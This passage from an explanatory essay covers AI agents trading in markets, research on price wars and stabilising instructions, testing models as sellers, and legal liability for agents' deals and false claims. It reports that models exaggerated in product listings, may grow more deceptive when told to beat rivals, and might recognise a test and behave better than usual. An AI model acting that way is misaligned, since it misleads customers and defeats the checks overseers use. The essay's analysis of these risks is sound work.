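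The proposed remedy was to instruct firms never to sell below cost or follow rivals' price cuts. With Gemini, bankruptcies fell to 7% only when all five firms had the instruction. When customers could compare all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all five had the instruction. Karten and colleagues then trained Qwen to keep the market stable, and firm survival rose from 21% to 87%.

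But the average price settled near $2, twice the unit cost. Firms have overheads, so some markup is necessary, but telling every seller to hold its price is close to what a cartel would do. The researchers' overall score rewards stable prices and profits, so sellers could score well while customers overpaid. If the aim is only to stop restaurant D from losing money, a price floor in its own software would be enough, without any instruction about rivals' prices.

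### Testing models as sellers

Tang and colleagues recommend testing models as sellers before anyone uses them to sell. A short version of their experiment could serve as the test, since three rewrites were enough to expose Gemini's exaggeration.

A developer could run such a test before releasing a model, but the result might not apply to the agent that a shop uses. The shop can add instructions to beat a rival or train the model on sales, either of which could make it more deceptive. A marketplace would therefore need to test the finished agent and repeat the test after each update. A model might also recognize the test and behave better than usual, so the marketplace would need to check live listings too.

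### Who answers for an agent's deal or false claim

In American law, using an agent does not usually let a principal escape a deal. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. D's owner would therefore probably have to honour the $12 price if his agent had the authority to set it.

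Courts can sometimes undo a contract because of a software mistake, but the legal test is hard to meet. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that a trading platform had breached its contract by reversing trades that two programs made at about 250 times the market price after a technical fault. To decide whether one side had exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but a language model can exploit an error that nobody anticipated, so a court may learn little from what its developer knew.

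A business is generally responsible for what its agent tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a deceptive claim without proving that the seller meant to deceive, so B's owner could be liable even if he never read what his agent wrote.

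Lawmakers and officials have more recently taken the same position. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The American antitrust official Daniel Glad has rejected a similar excuse for price-fixing. Since April 2025, Britain's competition authority has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

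These rules are harder to apply when only a machine reads the false claim. The FTC usually judges a claim by whether it would mislead a reasonable consumer, but the customer may never see the listing her agent acted on. Wang cites the FTC's guidance on endorsements and search advertising but leaves open whether it applies to descriptions written for agents. When a customer pays for a dinner she can't eat, the harm is easy to show. A company whose coding agent picks a useless data tool may have to rely on contract law instead, since many consumer protections do not cover business buyers.

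The law also does little about a bad deal that involves no false statement. C told no lies when it sold its $30 dinner, so the customer probably couldn't recover the $8 her agent lost her by not waiting for A. She might have a claim against the agent's developer, depending on its terms of service and what it promised her, but few people would sue over $8.
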